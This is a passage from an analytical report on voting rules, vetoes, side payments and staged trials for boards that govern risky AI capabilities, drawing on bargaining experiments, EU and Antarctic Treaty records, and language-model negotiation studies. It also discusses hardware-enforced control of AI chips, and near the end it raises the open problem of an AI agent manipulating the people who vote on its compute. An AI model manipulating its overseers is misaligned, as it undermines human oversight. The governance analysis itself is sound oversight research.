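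A rule against side payments would remove this reason to wait, but a veto would then be the only option for a member facing a real loss. When the trial is clearly worthwhile, a fixed, non-negotiable payment may be better than either banning side payments or negotiating them.

### When people refuse money

Swiss survey evidence suggests that offering a payment can make people less willing to agree, whereas all these calculations assume that it can only make C more willing. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear-waste repository in their community, first without compensation and then with it. Acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% among 305 residents in one survey and from 41.0% to 27.4% among 206 residents in another, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). The size of the offer made no difference.

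Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain the drop as motivation crowding-out. Some residents were willing to accept the repository as a civic duty, and the offer of money made them see it as a poor deal instead. But the same people answered both questions, so some may have changed their answer because they thought a second question called for a different one.

Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, avoided this weakness by randomly assigning 6,568 German respondents to different offers. They asked each person to vote in an imaginary referendum on a new power line nearby. Without compensation, 66.8% voted yes. Among those offered €100, €250 or €500 a year for their household, 62.6% did, a much smaller drop than in Switzerland. Payments that the community had to spend on nature conservation made no significant difference.

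The negative effect was limited to the two smaller household payments. It was no longer statistically significant when Simora and colleagues left out city residents, who are unlikely to live near a new line. But they found no sign that money increased support.

Their follow-up questions suggest that the offer itself led some people to expect harm, a reason that has little to do with civic duty. Of those who voted no after an offer of compensation, 37% said they had taken the payment as a sign that the power line would do harm, while only 10% said the offer was too low. A member of an AI board could reasonably make the same inference. Suppose C believes there is a 75% chance that a capability is good, and that a developer with bad test results is twice as likely to offer money as one with good results. After an offer, C should lower its estimate to 60%, and it will usually need more compensation.

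Other evidence is more favourable to payments. Simora and colleagues cite Cohen and others (2016), who found that community compensation slightly increased acceptance in most European Union countries, though not in Germany. *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) concludes from a randomised experiment that a local referendum combined with economic incentives could solve the problem of siting a nuclear-waste repository. In a more recent Swiss survey, gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71% agreed that the host region should receive a reward as long as it was not excessive. Most respondents would not live near the repository, so their answers are weak evidence of whether a payment would win over the host region.

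Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025) note in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* that research on paying landowners to protect nature is just as divided. They also worry that people who once protected nature without a reward may not do so again after payments end. Similarly, a safety agency that came to expect payment for each approval might become reluctant to approve even harmless trials without it.

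All these studies are about individuals, not companies or public agencies. A cloud provider would probably treat compensation as an ordinary business matter. An agency that sees safety as its duty might react more like the Swiss residents, especially if the public could see the payment as a bribe. The developer could offer to pay for precautions or a fund for victims instead of giving the agency money. If the board sets the amount by a standing rule before anyone tests the capability, the offer also reveals nothing about what the developer has found.

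## How people and language models bargain under majority, unanimity and vetoes

Most of the theory of side payments assumes that members accept any offer that leaves them slightly better off than refusing. Economists have tested this assumption by having small groups divide real money under different voting rules.

Most of these experiments use a game that Baron and Ferejohn introduced in 1989. A randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a sum, and everyone votes. If enough members agree, each receives the proposed share and the game ends. If not, the sum shrinks or the talks may break down. If the talks continue, the group again picks a proposer at random.

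### Majority and unanimity in groups of three

In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013), 48 Oxford students bargained in groups of three over how to divide £20, half under majority rule and half under unanimity. The sum shrank by 10% after each failed round.

In theory, the first proposal should pass under either rule. A member who rejects it can expect a third of the remaining 90%, or 30% of the original sum. Under majority rule, the proposer should therefore offer one member 30% and the other nothing, and keep 70%. Under unanimity, the proposer should offer each of them 30% and keep 40%.

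In the experiment, 87% of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Part of the gap arises because three people are less likely to agree than two. Individual students were also tougher when they had a veto under unanimity, rejecting 64% of offers at the predicted level of about 30%, compared with 48% under majority rule. Once an offer exceeded 31%, the rule made no significant difference.

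Miller and Vanberg attribute the toughness to what a member risks by voting no. Under majority rule, the next proposer may leave that member out, but under unanimity the proposer still needs their vote. In 22 cases under unanimity, a student rejected an offer that would have counted. The rejected offers averaged 28% of the sum, and the next offers to these students averaged 32%. Because the sum had shrunk from £20 to £18, the average offer rose from £5.60 to £5.76, and each rejection cost the group £2.

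The members whom unanimity protected gained more than they lost to delay. In the last ten periods under majority rule, 78% of proposals gave one member nothing, so each student had roughly a one-in-four chance of being left out. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each member at least 30%. If later rounds had the same pass rates as the first, delay would cost a group about £0.82 under unanimity and £0.29 under majority rule. The difference is 18 pence per person, which a cautious member might pay to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

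Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that proposals fail more often in larger groups under both majority and unanimity rule. Unanimity caused more delay than majority rule in both small and large groups but, contrary to what Buchanan and Tullock had expected, the gap was no wider in large groups.

### When a majority agrees too soon

Delay is wasteful in these games because the sum can only shrink. A board waiting for evidence, however, may have more to divide later. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) reports that, in theory, majority rule can be inefficient in such a setting, while unanimity never is.

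To see why, suppose three members can divide 10 today or 14 tomorrow, when the talks end. Tomorrow's proposer will take everything, since the others get nothing if they refuse. Each member has an equal chance of being that proposer, so each expects a third of 14, or 4.67, from waiting. Under majority rule, today's proposer can give one member 4.67 and keep 5.33, so those two agree today and the group loses the extra 4. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to give both of the others 4.67, leaving only 0.67, so it prefers to wait.

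The laboratory results in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* support the predicted ranking of majority and unanimity rule. But behaviour under majority rule was far from the exact predictions, because people shared more equally than the theory assumes and had less reason to fear exclusion from later agreements. For an AI board, the results weaken the case against unanimity when members disagree about whether to act now or wait.

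### Members with different fallback payoffs

In the experiments with a shrinking sum, a member left out of an agreement was no worse off than if bargaining had failed, because failure paid everyone zero. A public agency that expects harm from a trial can be left worse off by an agreement. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) comes closer to the agency's situation by giving members something to lose.

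In the experiment, 240 students in Bilbao bargained in groups of three over how to divide 100 tokens worth €0.30 each. After a failed proposal, the talks had a one-in-three chance of breaking down, in which case each member received a fallback payoff that everyone knew from the start. The three fallback payoffs always added up to 60 tokens, so an agreement gave the group 40 more tokens than a breakdown.

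When all three members had a fallback of 20, 77% of first proposals passed under majority rule and 46% under unanimity. The gap was wider when fallbacks were unequal.

| Fallback payoffs | Rule | First proposals passed | Average payoffs, in the same order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | Majority | 78% | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 | 95.3 |
| 0, 20, 40 | Unanimity | 30% | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 | 83.7 |
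| 0, 0, 60 | Majority | 79% | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 | 94.7 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Unanimity | 38% | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 | 83.4 |

Groups achieved about 88% of the possible gain under majority rule and about 59% under unanimity, but the member with the most to lose did far better under unanimity. Under majority rule, a member with a fallback of 60 received 28.5 on average, less than half of what it would have received if the talks had failed at once.

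The reason is that a member with a good fallback requires a larger share in return for its vote. Under unanimity, the proposer has to offer that share, but under majority rule it can turn to a member who will accept less. When the two possible partners had different fallbacks and the proposer made an offer to only one of them, it chose the one with the lower fallback 85% of the time. On an AI board that divides the gains from a capability, a safety agency that is content with the safe option would be the natural member to leave out.

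The bargainers with fallbacks of 0 and 20 earned more under majority rule, and the one with a fallback of 40 earned more under unanimity. The example board would split the same way over which rule to use.

Many of the rejections under unanimity hurt the people who made them. When all fallbacks were 20 tokens, an equal split of 34, 33 and 33 passed 85% of the time, while a split of 40, 30 and 30 passed only 38%. Miller and colleagues calculate that a member who refused could expect about 26.4 tokens, so refusing 30 was a mistake for anyone who cared only about money. They suggest that people make more mistakes when they lose less by making them. A member who rejects a typical offer of 40 under majority rule gives up about 12 tokens, while one who rejects an equal share under unanimity gives up only about 7.

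Even though unanimity gave every member a veto, those with a fallback of 60 averaged slightly less than 60, because some of them voted for offers below their fallback.

### A single veto player

In *Veto power in committees*, Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) gave only one member of each three-person committee a veto. A proposal needed two votes to pass, including the veto player's. The sum being divided shrank after each failed proposal, by 50% in "urgent" committees and by 5% in the others (Sung 2007, *Dissertation abstract*).

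In the standard theory, a veto player can expect a larger share when a failed proposal reduces the sum less. If each of the three members is equally likely to propose, the veto player can expect 43% of the sum when each failure halves it and 84% when each failure reduces it by 5%. When waiting reduces the sum only slightly, the veto player can hold out for its own turn to propose. The other two members compete to be its partner, so neither can ask for much.

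In an experiment by Kagel and colleagues, committees with a veto player took longer to decide than those without one, and their members agreed less often on the outcome. Non-veto players were substantially more willing to compromise than veto players. Having a veto greatly increased a member's bargaining power when that member also made the proposal. Miller and Vanberg note in their summary of the experiment that veto players received larger shares whether or not they were the proposer.

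The veto player's advantage can grow when the same committee meets repeatedly. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) studies three members who divide a fixed sum in every period. A proposal again needs votes from the veto player and one other member. If it fails, the previous division stays in force, much as a running trial continues in Anesi and Bowen's model.

Suppose three members, one of whom has a veto, each start with 4 out of 12 and care only about the current period. The veto player proposes 8 for itself, 4 for the second member and nothing for the third. The second member loses nothing and votes yes. When the veto player next proposes, it can take all 12 with the vote of the third member, who now has nothing to lose, and then block any later change.

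Patient members resist this. The first member foresees that agreeing will weaken its position later, so it demands extra money now. This slows the rise in the veto player's share, but Nunnari shows that for any degree of patience and any starting division, there is an equilibrium in which the veto player comes arbitrarily close to getting the whole sum. His laboratory experiments support the main predictions. Most agreements gave money only to the veto player and one partner, and the veto player's share rose over time, faster in the less patient committees.

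Promises to share future revenue are unreliable when only the developer has a veto, because the developer can promise C a share to win its support and later vote with B to take it back. In Nunnari's model, letting the veto player propose less often only slows this process. If only the other members may propose, the veto player cannot get more than its starting share.

### Groups that choose their own quota

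In the experiments above, the researchers set the voting rule. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025), 17 groups of five instead chose how many yes votes a decision would need, from one to five. Each group chose again before each of nine rounds.

The group then had to agree on a point on a grid. Each member had a different favourite point and started with $30, from which the experimenters deducted a penalty for the distance between that favourite and the chosen point. The penalty represents Buchanan and Tullock's external costs. The group also paid a fee, representing decision costs, for each vote the proposer collected. When members chose the quota, they knew the size of the penalty and the fee, but not where anyone's favourite point would be.

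The table gives the average number of yes votes that participants wanted to require.

| Penalty per unit of distance | Fee of $2 per vote | Fee of $1 | Fee of $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 2.18 | 2.49 | 2.78 |
| $0.25 | 2.16 | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| $0.50 | 2.31 | 2.66 | 3.66 |

The pattern broadly matches Buchanan and Tullock's prediction, but the fee mattered more than the penalty. When votes were expensive, a penalty five times as high barely raised the quota people wanted. An AI board whose procedures are slow and costly might likewise require too few votes for a dangerous decision.

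No group chose unanimity. Groups failed to decide in 7 of 153 rounds, always when the quota was three or four votes. In all eight rounds where some groups required two votes and others three, those that required two earned more on average. Hoffer and Niederjohn conclude that lower quotas lead to higher profits in general, but their figures for a quota of one are unreliable because two of the reported averages, $318 and $178.50, exceed the $150 that five members could have earned together.

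The design also favours low quotas, because no decision could leave anyone worse off than failing to agree. If a group could not agree within two minutes or three votes, every member received nothing. By contrast, when an AI board fails to agree on a new trial, its members keep the safe payoff, and a bad decision could leave some of them much worse off.

### Language models as representatives

Organisations might one day let language models negotiate for them, and models may not bargain as people do. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one language model play three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative controlled the final offer, and then all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each group received a known fallback payoff.

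In the first study, GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the parties' interests conflicted. Each game had eight possible plans, only one of which benefited everyone. The proposer made an opening offer, the others replied with counteroffers, and the proposer then made a final offer. Ali ran each game under both voting rules and with two ways of showing the counteroffers, which gave 24 final offers per rule.

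Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each of those 15 left one party worse off than its fallback. All 15 would have failed if they had needed three votes. Under unanimity, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone. Unanimity therefore prevented the harmful deals, but the models rarely agreed on the plan that would have helped all three parties.

The two representatives who did not control the final offer never proposed that plan in their 24 counteroffers under unanimity. So the proposer was not solely responsible for the missed agreements in these games. Ali's later experiments, with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, separate the roles more clearly. These games had four plans, two of which would benefit everyone. Before the final offer, the party that stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan publicly requested one of the four. The payoffs in one game were as follows.

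| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |
| Plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |

The proposer offered the plan that would have given it 77. The requesting party would have lost 9 under that plan and voted no, which left the proposer with 41. A compromise that also benefited the other two parties would have given the proposer 57. Someone who saw only the vote might think the requesting party had blocked a deal, but it had asked for one that everyone had reason to accept.

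In all 60 games of the final experiment, the requesting party asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. Ali gave the proposer's decision to two copies of the model. Both received this request and a reminder that an offer needed three yes votes, but only one saw how many parties would gain from each plan. The number of games that ended in an agreement benefiting everyone rose from 6 without this count to 31 with it, an increase of 42 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19 to 59).

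Voters approved all 37 offers that would benefit everyone, and the party facing a loss rejected each of the other 83. Agreements were therefore missed because of what the proposer chose to put to a vote. Removing the veto would have let harmful offers through without making the proposer more likely to offer a compromise.

Even with the count, the proposer did little better than chance. Choosing among the four plans at random would have proposed a mutually beneficial one in about 30 of the 60 games, and the requested plan was mutually beneficial in all 60. The proposer could also have succeeded by picking any plan marked with a three, so the result does not show that it learned to predict votes.

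Ali is the sole author, and the work covers a narrow case. All payoffs were known, the proposer could make only one final offer, and the same model played every role within a study. Voters saw the offer explicitly compared with their own fallback. Ali tested the count with binding votes only on Qwen and only under unanimity. Both models were more than a year old when the work appeared, and newer ones might propose better plans.

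Students with a veto often rejected offers that would have left them better off, because they hoped for more or thought the offer unfair. The Qwen voters never rejected such offers, but they had no later round in which to ask for more. Agreements can therefore fail under unanimity because voters turn down offers that would benefit them or because proposers are careless. A fixed, reasonably equal division might satisfy the voters in the first case, while a careless proposer needs better information or less control over the agenda.

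### The power to propose

A veto lets a member stop a harmful proposal but not put a better one to the vote. Letting the party that made the request put its own plan on the ballot would have been a simple remedy in Ali's games. Ali did not test this, but since the voters approved every offer that would benefit all three, the rule would probably have worked in most of the 60 games.

The procedure for making offers also affects bargaining among people. *Voting Rules in Multilateral Bargaining* (2018), by Tremewan and Vanberg, reports an experiment that relaxes the usual assumptions about procedure. Ali cites their work as evidence that unanimity can delay agreement in groups of three and that changing how members make offers can change who benefits.

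In experiments by Agranov and Tergiman, cited by Miller and colleagues, talking before the vote removed the costly delays under unanimity and made the shares more equal. Under majority rule, it let proposers keep more at the expense of weaker members, because possible partners competed for a place in the coalition. Miller and Vanberg had expected that stating demands in advance would increase delay under unanimity. With GPT-4.1, communication had no clear benefit, since proposers made no larger concessions when they could read the other representatives' messages.

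The right to propose also affects when a trial ends. In the model of Anesi and Bowen, any member may get a turn to propose stopping. Suppose instead that the example board uses majority rule but only A can make proposals. B and C have enough votes to stop the trial at B's stopping point of 1/3, but they have nothing to vote on until A proposes stopping at 1/9. The result is the same as if A had a veto, so a developer that sets an AI board's agenda can block any change, whatever the written voting rule.

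Participants in these bargaining experiments did not have to learn about a risky capability, so the experiments don't test Anesi and Bowen's combination of trials, vetoes and payments. The results do suggest that the smallest payments in the theory are too small to win consent in practice. Under unanimity, a payment of 0.053 would in theory win C's consent, but it leaves C with a gain of 0.001 and A with about 2.7, and students regularly rejected much better offers.

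If the members insisted on equal gains, each would gain 1.07, and A would have to give up about 45% of its benefits. A board that can transfer only a small share might then fail to agree, even though it has more than enough to compensate C. Students bargaining over a few pounds or euros may insist on equal shares more readily than organisations with professional negotiators. Even so, a developer that plans to cover only the other side's loss should expect a refusal.

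## Different rules for starting, widening, stopping and deadlock

So far, the example board has used one voting rule for every decision about a trial. Under unanimity, this prevented a short trial that all three members would have welcomed, because developer A could veto ending it. A board can avoid this problem by giving permission that expires, making a trial easier to stop than to start, voting again before each stage, or setting a deadline for decisions. Each of these choices shifts power between members and makes new mistakes possible.

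### Permission that expires

If permission for a trial has an expiry date, the board returns to the safe option on that date unless enough members vote to renew. Under unanimity, A can then no longer keep the trial going, and the public-safety member C can end it by voting against renewal.

Suppose the permission lasts 1 unit of time. If the trial has produced a success by then, everyone knows the capability is good and votes to renew. If it has not, the belief that the capability is good has fallen from 0.75 to 0.52, below C's stopping point of 2/3, so C refuses to renew. C votes to start because it expects 1.004 per unit of time from this arrangement, compared with 1 from the safe option. The longest term C would accept is 1.10, when the belief reaches 1/2 if there has been no success.

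Expiry prevents one member from prolonging a trial by refusing to end it, but it also makes the board more likely to abandon a good capability. With a term of 1, a good capability has a 37% chance of producing no success in time, compared with 10% under the plan that maximises the total payoff.

Members can use renewal votes to demand payment, even after a success. By then, renewal is worth 4 per unit of time to A and 0.25 to C, but A needs C's vote. If they split their joint gain equally, A pays C 1.875, even though C would benefit from renewal without the payment. A developer that expects this may invest less in the capability. The board can reduce the problem by requiring unanimity for renewal only until the first success, and a majority afterwards.

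### Harder to start than to stop

A board could instead require all three votes to start a trial and let any one member stop it, so C could safely agree to start. The rules compared here all require three votes to start, and no member can pay another.

| How the trial ends | C's payoff | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes to stop | 1 (no trial) | 3 |
| Two votes to stop | 1 (no trial) | 3 |
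| One vote to stop | 1.021 | 4.94 |
| Expires after 1 unit of time unless all renew | 1.004 | 5.93 |

Allowing two members to stop the trial does not help C, which would still have to wait for the commercial partner B.

A low quota for stopping works only with a high quota for restarting. If C could stop the trial alone but A and B could restart it by majority, they would do so at the next meeting. Members who can stop a trial must also be able to block its restart, so on a board of *n* members the two quotas must add up to at least *n* + 1. On a board of nine, for example, if three votes are enough to stop a trial, restarting it must take at least seven.

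If the quotas for starting and stopping add up to *n* + 1, one member is pivotal for both decisions. On the board of nine, the seventh most eager member is also the third most reluctant. That member decides whether the trial starts and when it ends, so it never has to refuse a trial for fear that it couldn't stop it. Anesi and Bowen's five-member committee could also start its trial if it still needed four votes to start but only two to stop.

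The new danger is that the most reluctant members stop too early, or threaten to. When the belief reaches 2/3, C loses nothing by stopping, so its threat is credible. If the trial continued to the group's best stopping point of 2/9, C would lose 0.12 per unit of time and A and B together would gain 2.69. C could demand any payment between those amounts. A payment near 0.12 would give the board a better trial and leave C no worse off, but a long argument over a larger payment could waste the gains. A low stopping quota also lets one member who is mistakenly alarmed end a good trial.

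### A vote before each stage

Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, studied whether formerly planned economies should reform everything at once or in steps. They found that gradual reform is easier to start because voters lose less by turning back after the first step than after the whole programme. This advantage depends on the first step revealing something about the remaining reforms. Otherwise, gradual reform only delays the benefits.

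Suppose C believes that a capability has a 60% chance of being good. C would gain 2 from full deployment if the capability is good and lose 5 if it is bad. That is an expected loss of 0.8, so C votes no. A first stage at one-tenth of the scale has an expected loss of 0.08. If C learns from that stage whether the capability is good, C can support full deployment if it is and block it if it isn't. Even if the delay reduces the later gain by 10%, the staged plan has an expected gain of 1.0 for C.

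Separate votes on each increase in users or permissions give the reluctant pivotal member a new chance to refuse, so the board doesn't commit to a wide deployment on evidence from a small one. The size of each increase also matters. After *n* uses without an incident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate is still about 3/*n*, so a next stage with ten times as many uses could produce about 30 incidents.

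The order of the stages affects who supports the later ones. Dewatripont and Roland recommend starting with reforms that are likely to benefit a majority, because the winners will accept less popular steps to avoid losing what they have gained. An AI board might first give access to firms that repair software. But a developer could exploit this effect. Suppose the first stage is worth 2 to C and the second leaves C worse off by 1. If the first stage can continue alone, C supports it and refuses the second. If A designs the first stage so that it cannot last without the second, C will accept both for a net gain of 1.

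More votes also mean more chances to reject a good capability. Suppose a capability must pass three votes, and before each vote five members with a common goal each run a new test that is correct 70% of the time. If a majority of the new tests decides each vote, a dangerous capability passes all three 0.4% of the time, but a good one passes only 59% of the time. If the board instead voted once, following the majority of all 15 tests, it would approve a dangerous capability 5% of the time and reject a good one 5% of the time. The board should therefore weigh all the evidence so far at each stage.

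### Deadlines for deciding

A committee can also lose the chance to approve a project by waiting too long. In *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Ginzburg (2024) analyses a project that two factions must both approve. It costs each the same amount but benefits only one. Neither knows which one will benefit, but news may reveal this at any time. The faction that won't benefit will then veto the project forever, so the two can agree only while they are uncertain.

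Call the factions X and Y, and suppose that news tends to arrive sooner if X is the winner. The longer they hear nothing, the more likely Y is to win. X therefore wants to approve the project early, while Y prefers to wait.

Suppose each faction loses 0.3 if the project goes ahead, and the winner gains 1. X has a 65% chance of winning. News arrives at a rate of 3 if the winner is X and 1 if it is Y, and the discount rate is 1. Immediate approval would be worth 0.35 to X and 0.05 to Y. By Ginzburg's formula, Y instead withholds approval for 0.23 units of time, until X's chance of winning has fallen to 54%. There is a 40% chance that news arrives first and ends the project.

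| | X expects | Y expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at once | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Waiting without a deadline | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

If the committee could not approve the project after the first meeting, Y would have to choose between 0.05 and nothing, so Y would vote yes. Such a deadline takes away Y's power to choose the date. Ginzburg proves that, when the factions would otherwise wait, a deadline raises the total payoff unless the project is expensive and X's faction is small. A compulsory waiting period never raises the total payoff.

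Oddly, when costs are high in the model, raising them further can make approval more likely. In this example, raising the cost to each faction from 0.45 to 0.49 increases the chance of approval from 42% to 49%. X would withdraw its support sooner, so Y has to agree sooner, which leaves less time for news to arrive.

Two of Ginzburg's assumptions limit how far this applies to an AI board. First, his committee learns while it waits, whereas a board running a trial learns from use. In Strulovici's model of learning from use, committees stop too early. Second, news in Ginzburg's model reveals only who gains from the project, not whether it is worth doing, which is what safety tests help assess. A deadline that cuts those tests short could lead the board to approve a dangerous capability. A deadline is therefore better suited to disputes about who will gain, after the members have seen the test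 results.

The result also depends on the rule that a proposal fails when time runs out. An opponent can therefore win by delaying the tests until the deadline, as a developer could if the proposal passed by default.

### What happens in a deadlock

If a rule requires a large majority either to approve or to refuse a proposal, a vote can end with neither. European Union votes on genetically modified crops have ended this way for two decades. The European Commission drafts a decision on each application, and the member states vote on the draft. Since November 2014, a qualified majority has required 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. If there is no such majority for or against, the result is "no opinion". An appeal committee of member states then votes, and if it also gives no opinion, the Commission may adopt its own draft.

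EU member states never reached a qualified majority for or against a GM authorisation between the introduction of the current food and feed rules in 2003 and April 2015, according to the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015). The review's annex (European Commission, 2015) gives the vote counts for crops intended for cultivation. In 2007, ten states supported a GM potato, eleven opposed it and six abstained. In an informal vote in 2014, nineteen of the 28 states opposed a type of GM maize and five supported it, but the nineteen still fell short of a qualified majority.

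The pattern continued in 2024, when the European Commission adopted ten GM food and feed decisions listed in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). All ten had received no opinion twice, three of them in votes held in autumn 2023. They were the only cases of "no opinion" reported for 2024 among the EU's health and food-safety committees, which gave 1,066 positive opinions. Deadlock was also rare across all the EU's committees in 2012, when 82 of 1,946 votes ended without an opinion.

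The European Commission can refuse an authorisation after a deadlock, but it cannot postpone the decision indefinitely. It wrote that it had been unable to justify an EU-wide ban on products that the European Food Safety Authority considered safe. A deadlock therefore usually led to approval, and the Commission, which drafted the proposal, held the power. This arrangement may also have influenced the votes, since a government could abstain or oppose a product to please voters at home, knowing that the Commission would decide. The counts do not show how often that happened.

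A nine-member AI board that needs six votes to approve and six to refuse would have the same gap, because a five-to-four vote would do neither. The decision would then go to the person or body named in the board's rules, and who that is may matter more than either quota.

The Antarctic Treaty meetings use a different fallback, which is to keep existing arrangements. They decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party with a vote objects. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) classified 366 working papers that countries had submitted since 1991. The parties adopted 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements (220 of 276) at the meeting where they were submitted, but only 38% of proposals for new arrangements.

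A veto could explain this difference. If a party blocks a revision, the old arrangement usually remains, so the revision only has to improve slightly on something everyone has already accepted. A new proposal requires the parties to accept more. In 2022, for example, all but one member of the treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for the emperor penguin, but the proposal failed. In 2025, China still opposed protection for the whole species, but it helped propose a revised management plan for one penguin colony, and that plan passed.

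The figures do not isolate the effect of the veto, because every proposal in the sample faced one. Measuring it would require a comparison with similar proposals decided under another rule. Revisions and new proposals also differ in other ways, since many revisions are routine reviews that the treaty requires, new proposals may be broader, and countries can revise only what has already passed. The gap between the two groups fell from 42 percentage points to 28 after van Elteren and Kleshnina adjusted for the type of agenda item, the period and whether a proposal concerned a particular site.

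Much of the gap also arose because new proposals took longer to adopt. In a smaller sample, limited to proposals that sought a formal decision and had a known outcome, 97% of revisions and 83% of new proposals were adopted within two meetings. The adjusted gap at that point was 10 points, and two checks with different methods could not rule out a gap of zero. Meetings recorded outright disagreement on only 7% of new proposals, and more often postponed them or agreed without a formal decision.

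If AI boards behave similarly, a developer has reason to win a small permission first and present later expansions as revisions. A board can guard against this by treating every increase in users or permissions as a new proposal.

### Approval built into chips

Some AI proposals would enforce a board's decision through hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a secure processor that enforces agreed rules. Every approver, probably a major state or group of states, would have to digitally sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months. If the approvers had not all agreed on a replacement, a majority could extend the existing rules. Without a replacement or an extension, the chips would lock.

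The extension is meant to prevent blackmail. Without it, a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's chips. But extension by majority also removes the protection that expiry gave C, because A and B on the example board could keep extending the trial. The board could prevent this by limiting the number of extensions so that the total time stayed below the 1.10 that C would accept.

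Aarne and Petrie also consider a system in which *k* of *n* votes can change the rules. If a change needs ten of fifteen votes, a state with six can block it alone, while a state with fewer might face rules aimed at its own chips. They expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto. A state might care less about a veto if its chips reverted to a baseline set of rules when approval lapsed. The baseline would always allow small computations and could allow most uses other than AI research and development. Aarne and Petrie think this fallback would be technically very difficult to implement in early versions, and that even with it, major states would refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

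Under a voluntary agreement, an outvoted member can ignore the vote. Chips of this kind would address this weakness, but only if nobody could tamper with them or build a large secret supply of ordinary chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose factory inspections and a chip register.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people affected by an AI agent control how much computing power it receives. In each period, they spend a special currency for or against the agent. The system adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the sum. Five supporters who spend 4 each therefore produce support of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who spends 36 produces opposition of 36. Net support is 64, although the opponent spent more than the five supporters combined. Greater net support releases more computing power, up to a safety limit set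 by outside evaluators. The licence expires at the end of the period.

The agent needs a larger margin of support to start than to continue, which prevents it from switching on and off after small changes in opinion. This also makes it harder to stop a running agent than to block a new one. Suppose the margins are 50 to start and 20 to continue. A lone opponent would have to spend more than 50 to prevent the agent from starting, and more than 80 to stop it once it was running. Five opponents could stop it by spending just over 3.2 each, or just over 16 in total. The formula therefore favours widespread concerns over concentrated ones, which puts a public agency that bears most of the harm at a disadvantage.

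Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from the scheme. They also leave open how to stop an agent from manipulating the people who vote on it.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that ethics reviews of AI research with military uses fail because nobody has the power to refuse. They propose binding vetoes over the transfer and deployment of research, held partly by the communities at risk. A veto would apply only when a project met conditions written in advance, such as a credible plan for military use, and opponents of the veto could appeal. Such conditions would make it harder for a member to demand payment in return for not vetoing.

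The paper's evidence for the benefits of a veto is weak. In its mathematical model, a chain of six organisations has about a 13% chance of enforcing its responsibilities without a veto. With a veto, the model assumes that the chance is 100%. It also leaves out the useful projects that a veto might block.

### An illustration: rules for a three-stage trial

The following rules combine several of these choices and show how the board of A, B and C could govern a bug-finding model. All the figures are invented, and no board is known to use this combination of rules. Each use of the model earns A $600 and B $200. C can use the model to repair government software, but each security incident costs C $500,000.

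| Stage | Outside firms | Uses allowed in a three-month term | A's advance payment for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4,000 | $1.6 million |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | $4 million |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100,000 | $40 million |

A pays $400 per permitted use into a fund that covers C's losses. This is enough for eight incidents per 10,000 uses. The board fixes this price before stage 1, and members may not pay for votes afterwards. Unspent money stays in the fund for later incidents, so C does not profit from voting yes.

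| Decision | Votes needed | If the vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| Start stage 1 | All three | The model stays unused |
| Renew a stage for another term | Two, including C's | One month at the stage below to let customers leave, then the trial ends |
| Move to the next stage | Two, including C's, within 30 days of sharing all test results | The current stage continues until its term ends |
| Pause after an incident | Any one member | No pause |
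| Resume after a pause | Two, including C's, within 14 days | The trial drops back one stage, or ends if it is at stage 1 |

The board may move to the next stage only if the record shows, with 95% confidence, that the incident rate is below eight per 10,000 uses. That takes about 3,750 uses with no incidents, 5,930 with one and 7,870 with two. The board checks the record only at the end of a term, because checking more often would give a dangerous capability more chances to pass by luck.

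In a favourable case, stage 1 ends after 4,000 uses without an incident. The incident rate could still be as high as 7.5 per 10,000, which is just below the limit. The members share their test results, A and C vote for stage 2, and A pays $4 million into the fund. Stage 2 has two incidents in 10,000 uses, which cost C $1 million. Based on both stages, the incident rate could now be as high as 4.5 per 10,000. Stage 3 could therefore have as many as about 45 incidents, costing $22.5 million, which A's next payment would cover.

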